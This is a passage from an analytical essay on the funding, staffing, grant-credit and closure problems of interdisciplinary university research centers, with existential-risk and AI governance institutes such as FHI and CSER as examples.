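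The fitted equation implies that about 20.5% of single-field proposals (a score of 0) succeeded, compared with 14.7% of the most interdisciplinary ones (a score of 1). At these rates, a team would need about five applications to win one grant for single-field work and about seven for the most interdisciplinary work. The pattern remained after adjustment for the type of university, the main research field and the number of lead researchers.

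Success fell with mixing in nearly every field, so averaging between successful and unsuccessful fields doesn't seem to explain the drop. If it did, mixing would have helped applicants from the less successful fields.

Bromham and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. Panels may lack anyone able to judge the whole proposal, or the proposals may be less focused and, on average, not as good. Gabriele Bammer, who studies interdisciplinary research, favors the first explanation, arguing in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded* that specialists in one discipline may be poorly equipped to evaluate a plan for combining several. The journal evidence from Leahey and colleagues casts some doubt on this, since reviewers did not seem to delay interdisciplinary work. But that evidence covers only two journals, and a grant panel has to judge a plan, which is harder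 than judging a finished paper.

Existential-risk centers have mostly avoided this competition by getting money from private foundations such as Open Philanthropy, which can rely on their own staff to judge proposals. A center that loses such a donor may have to apply to public funders with the kind of proposal that did worst in Australia.

### Answering to a center and a department

A professor who joins a center takes on a second set of obligations without giving up the first. Sociologists call the pressure of owing different things to two groups "role strain." Boardman's 2006 thesis, *University research centers and the composition of academic work*, combined a national survey of university scientists with interviews at centers funded by the US National Science Foundation. In the survey, a center's size and mix of disciplines were among the features that increased the time members spent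 on research, grants and committee work. Interviewees reported heavier workloads when their center had no ties to a department.

That last finding points to a risk of making a center independent. A professor can satisfy both a center and a department with one seminar or one doctoral student if the two cooperate, but has to satisfy each separately if they have nothing to do with each other. The thesis relies on scientists' own accounts of how they spend their time, though, and people who like being busy may choose large centers.

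Working at a center is riskier for junior professors because their department usually starts the case for promotion and judges it by the standards of its discipline. A center's director can write a supportive letter but cannot grant tenure. Drawing on Boardman and Bozeman's *Role Strain in University Research Centers* (2007), Sabharwal and Hu suggest that junior members may spend so much time on a center's work that they become strangers in their own department. They also report that earlier studies disagree. A study of internal medicine researchers found no gain in publications for junior center members, while a study of an earthquake engineering center found that they published more. Engineers at an earthquake center may have colleagues in their home department who value the same work, but this is much less certain for a philosopher at an AI governance center.

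Leahey and colleagues cite evidence from Stanford that professors published less after they accepted joint appointments in two departments. The holder of Cambridge's joint post between Engineering and CFI may therefore publish fewer papers.

Centers and departments can also want to hire different people. According to Harvard Magazine's *Reengineering Arts and Sciences* (2024), Harvard's regional centers, such as those on Africa and China, had grown frustrated with departments such as economics and government, where scholars no longer tied their work to particular places. This made it harder for the centers to find directors and coordinate teaching. Departments were to start sharing annual hiring plans with related centers that spring. A center that sees the plan early can suggest candidates, but the department still decides whom to hire.

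### Credit for grants and the cost of extra offices

Many universities give part of a grant's income to the unit that wins it. Under some budget systems, a unit keeps most of what it earns and pays most of its own costs. Either arrangement gives a department head a reason to care which office submits a grant.

Suppose an engineering professor wins a grant that includes £100,000 for overhead. Under Cambridge's usual rule, departments receive 20% of that, or £20,000. If the application goes through the engineering department, that department gets the £20,000, and the center that provided the office and the co-authors gets nothing. If it goes through the center, the center gets the money, and the engineering department, which still pays the professor's salary, may question what it gets in return. They can agree to take £10,000 each, but that may not cover either one's costs, and they have to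 negotiate the split again for the next grant.

A university can reduce some of this rivalry by changing who reports to whom. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe a system at the University of Kansas in which directors of research centers report to the same central research office as the departments do. They list advantages including shared equipment and shared help with managing grants. They also mention the University of California, Davis, which set up budgets that run across its units. These descriptions of promising arrangements include no comparison group, so they do not show how much difference the arrangements made.

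Shared help with grants matters because every center is tempted to set up its own office. A department already has people who handle contracts and accounts. A center that hires its own staff duplicates some of their work but cannot replace them, because the department still has to approve the result. FHI's operations staff were in that position. Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, whose centers share a manager, is closer to the Kansas model.

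A faculty can also end up subsidizing its centers without having planned to. Harvard Magazine reports that during the pandemic, financial planners in Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences tried to find out how its centers were funded and why some drew on the faculty's unrestricted money. A dean who discovers such a subsidy when money is short will want either to end it or to have more say over the center.

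### Centers that universities expect to close

Universities value centers partly because they are easier to close than departments. Harvard's *Provost's Statement about the Establishment of Centers* describes centers as flexible units that a university can launch, grow, shrink, eliminate or absorb, while departments and schools provide the stable foundations. The provost also complains that some centers began with a donor's interests or an enterprising professor, without enough input from the school's leaders, and had little connection with the school's main purpose. FHI was also started by a philosopher with a donor's gift.

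Deans are more inclined to look for centers to cut when there are many of them. In Harvard Magazine's *Getting Centered*, the historian Bernard Bailyn recalls that in the late 1940s and early 1950s, members of Harvard's history faculty belonged to only one center outside their department, which studied Russia. By the time of the article, there were at least ten such centers. The deans were concerned about organizational overload, which even a center with excellent research can add to.

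Closures also distort comparisons between center members and other academics. Sabharwal and Hu sampled people who were still professors at research universities, so their sample excluded anyone who had left for a company or think tank after their center closed. If closures mostly push out junior people on short contracts, the center members who remain will look more successful than everyone who ever joined. CVs would not show why people left, since a researcher who left FHI because of the hiring freeze could have the same entries as one who left for a better job.

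### Researchers on fixed-term contracts

Combining distant fields probably reduces how much fixed-term researchers publish as much as it does for professors, because both have to learn another subject and explain their own. Leahey and colleagues included postdoctoral researchers who had published, and their results held among the youngest fifth of the sample and for papers from the first five years of a career. They also cite a national survey in which academics who worked outside the field of their doctorate reported fewer publications than those who stayed in it. Many of FHI's staff worked outside the field of their doctorate.

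The slower publication rate of interdisciplinary research is noticeable within a two-year contract, while citations to the resulting papers may take years to accumulate. A professor can wait for those citations, but a postdoctoral researcher has to apply for the next job with a shorter list of papers. Repeated collaboration reduces this slowdown, but a center that replaces most of its staff every two or three years keeps breaking up teams that have just learned to work together. By this reasoning, the Global Priorities Institute's four-year posts were better suited to interdisciplinary research than the shorter ones at FHI or Oxford's AI Governance Initiative.

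The gains from membership are less likely to carry over. Sabharwal and Hu studied only tenured and tenure-track faculty, and the members who clearly did better were full professors with reputations and grants of their own. That description fits Stuart Russell at CHAI but not a research scholar at FHI. A professor who joins a center and dislikes it can return to the department, whereas a researcher who moves to Oxford for a two-year contract has given up another job to take it. People willing to do that may be unusually committed to the subject or may have had fewer alternatives, and the Stanford data cannot show which.

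Philanthropy also changes what counts as success. Articles and citations are reasonable measures for academics who need promotion, but donors to existential-risk centers often want advice to governments or a new line of research, which is the kind of work FHI did. A center could do badly by Leahey's measures and still give its donors what they paid for. Its researchers would then have to find their next jobs with employers who share the donors' priorities, and most university departments do not.

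Role strain also took a different form at FHI. Most of its researchers had no duties in another department, so it was mainly the director and operations staff who dealt with the conflict between the institute's habits and the faculty's rules. The older research on professors fits some newer posts much better, such as CSER's assistant professorships, whose holders may report to a second department.
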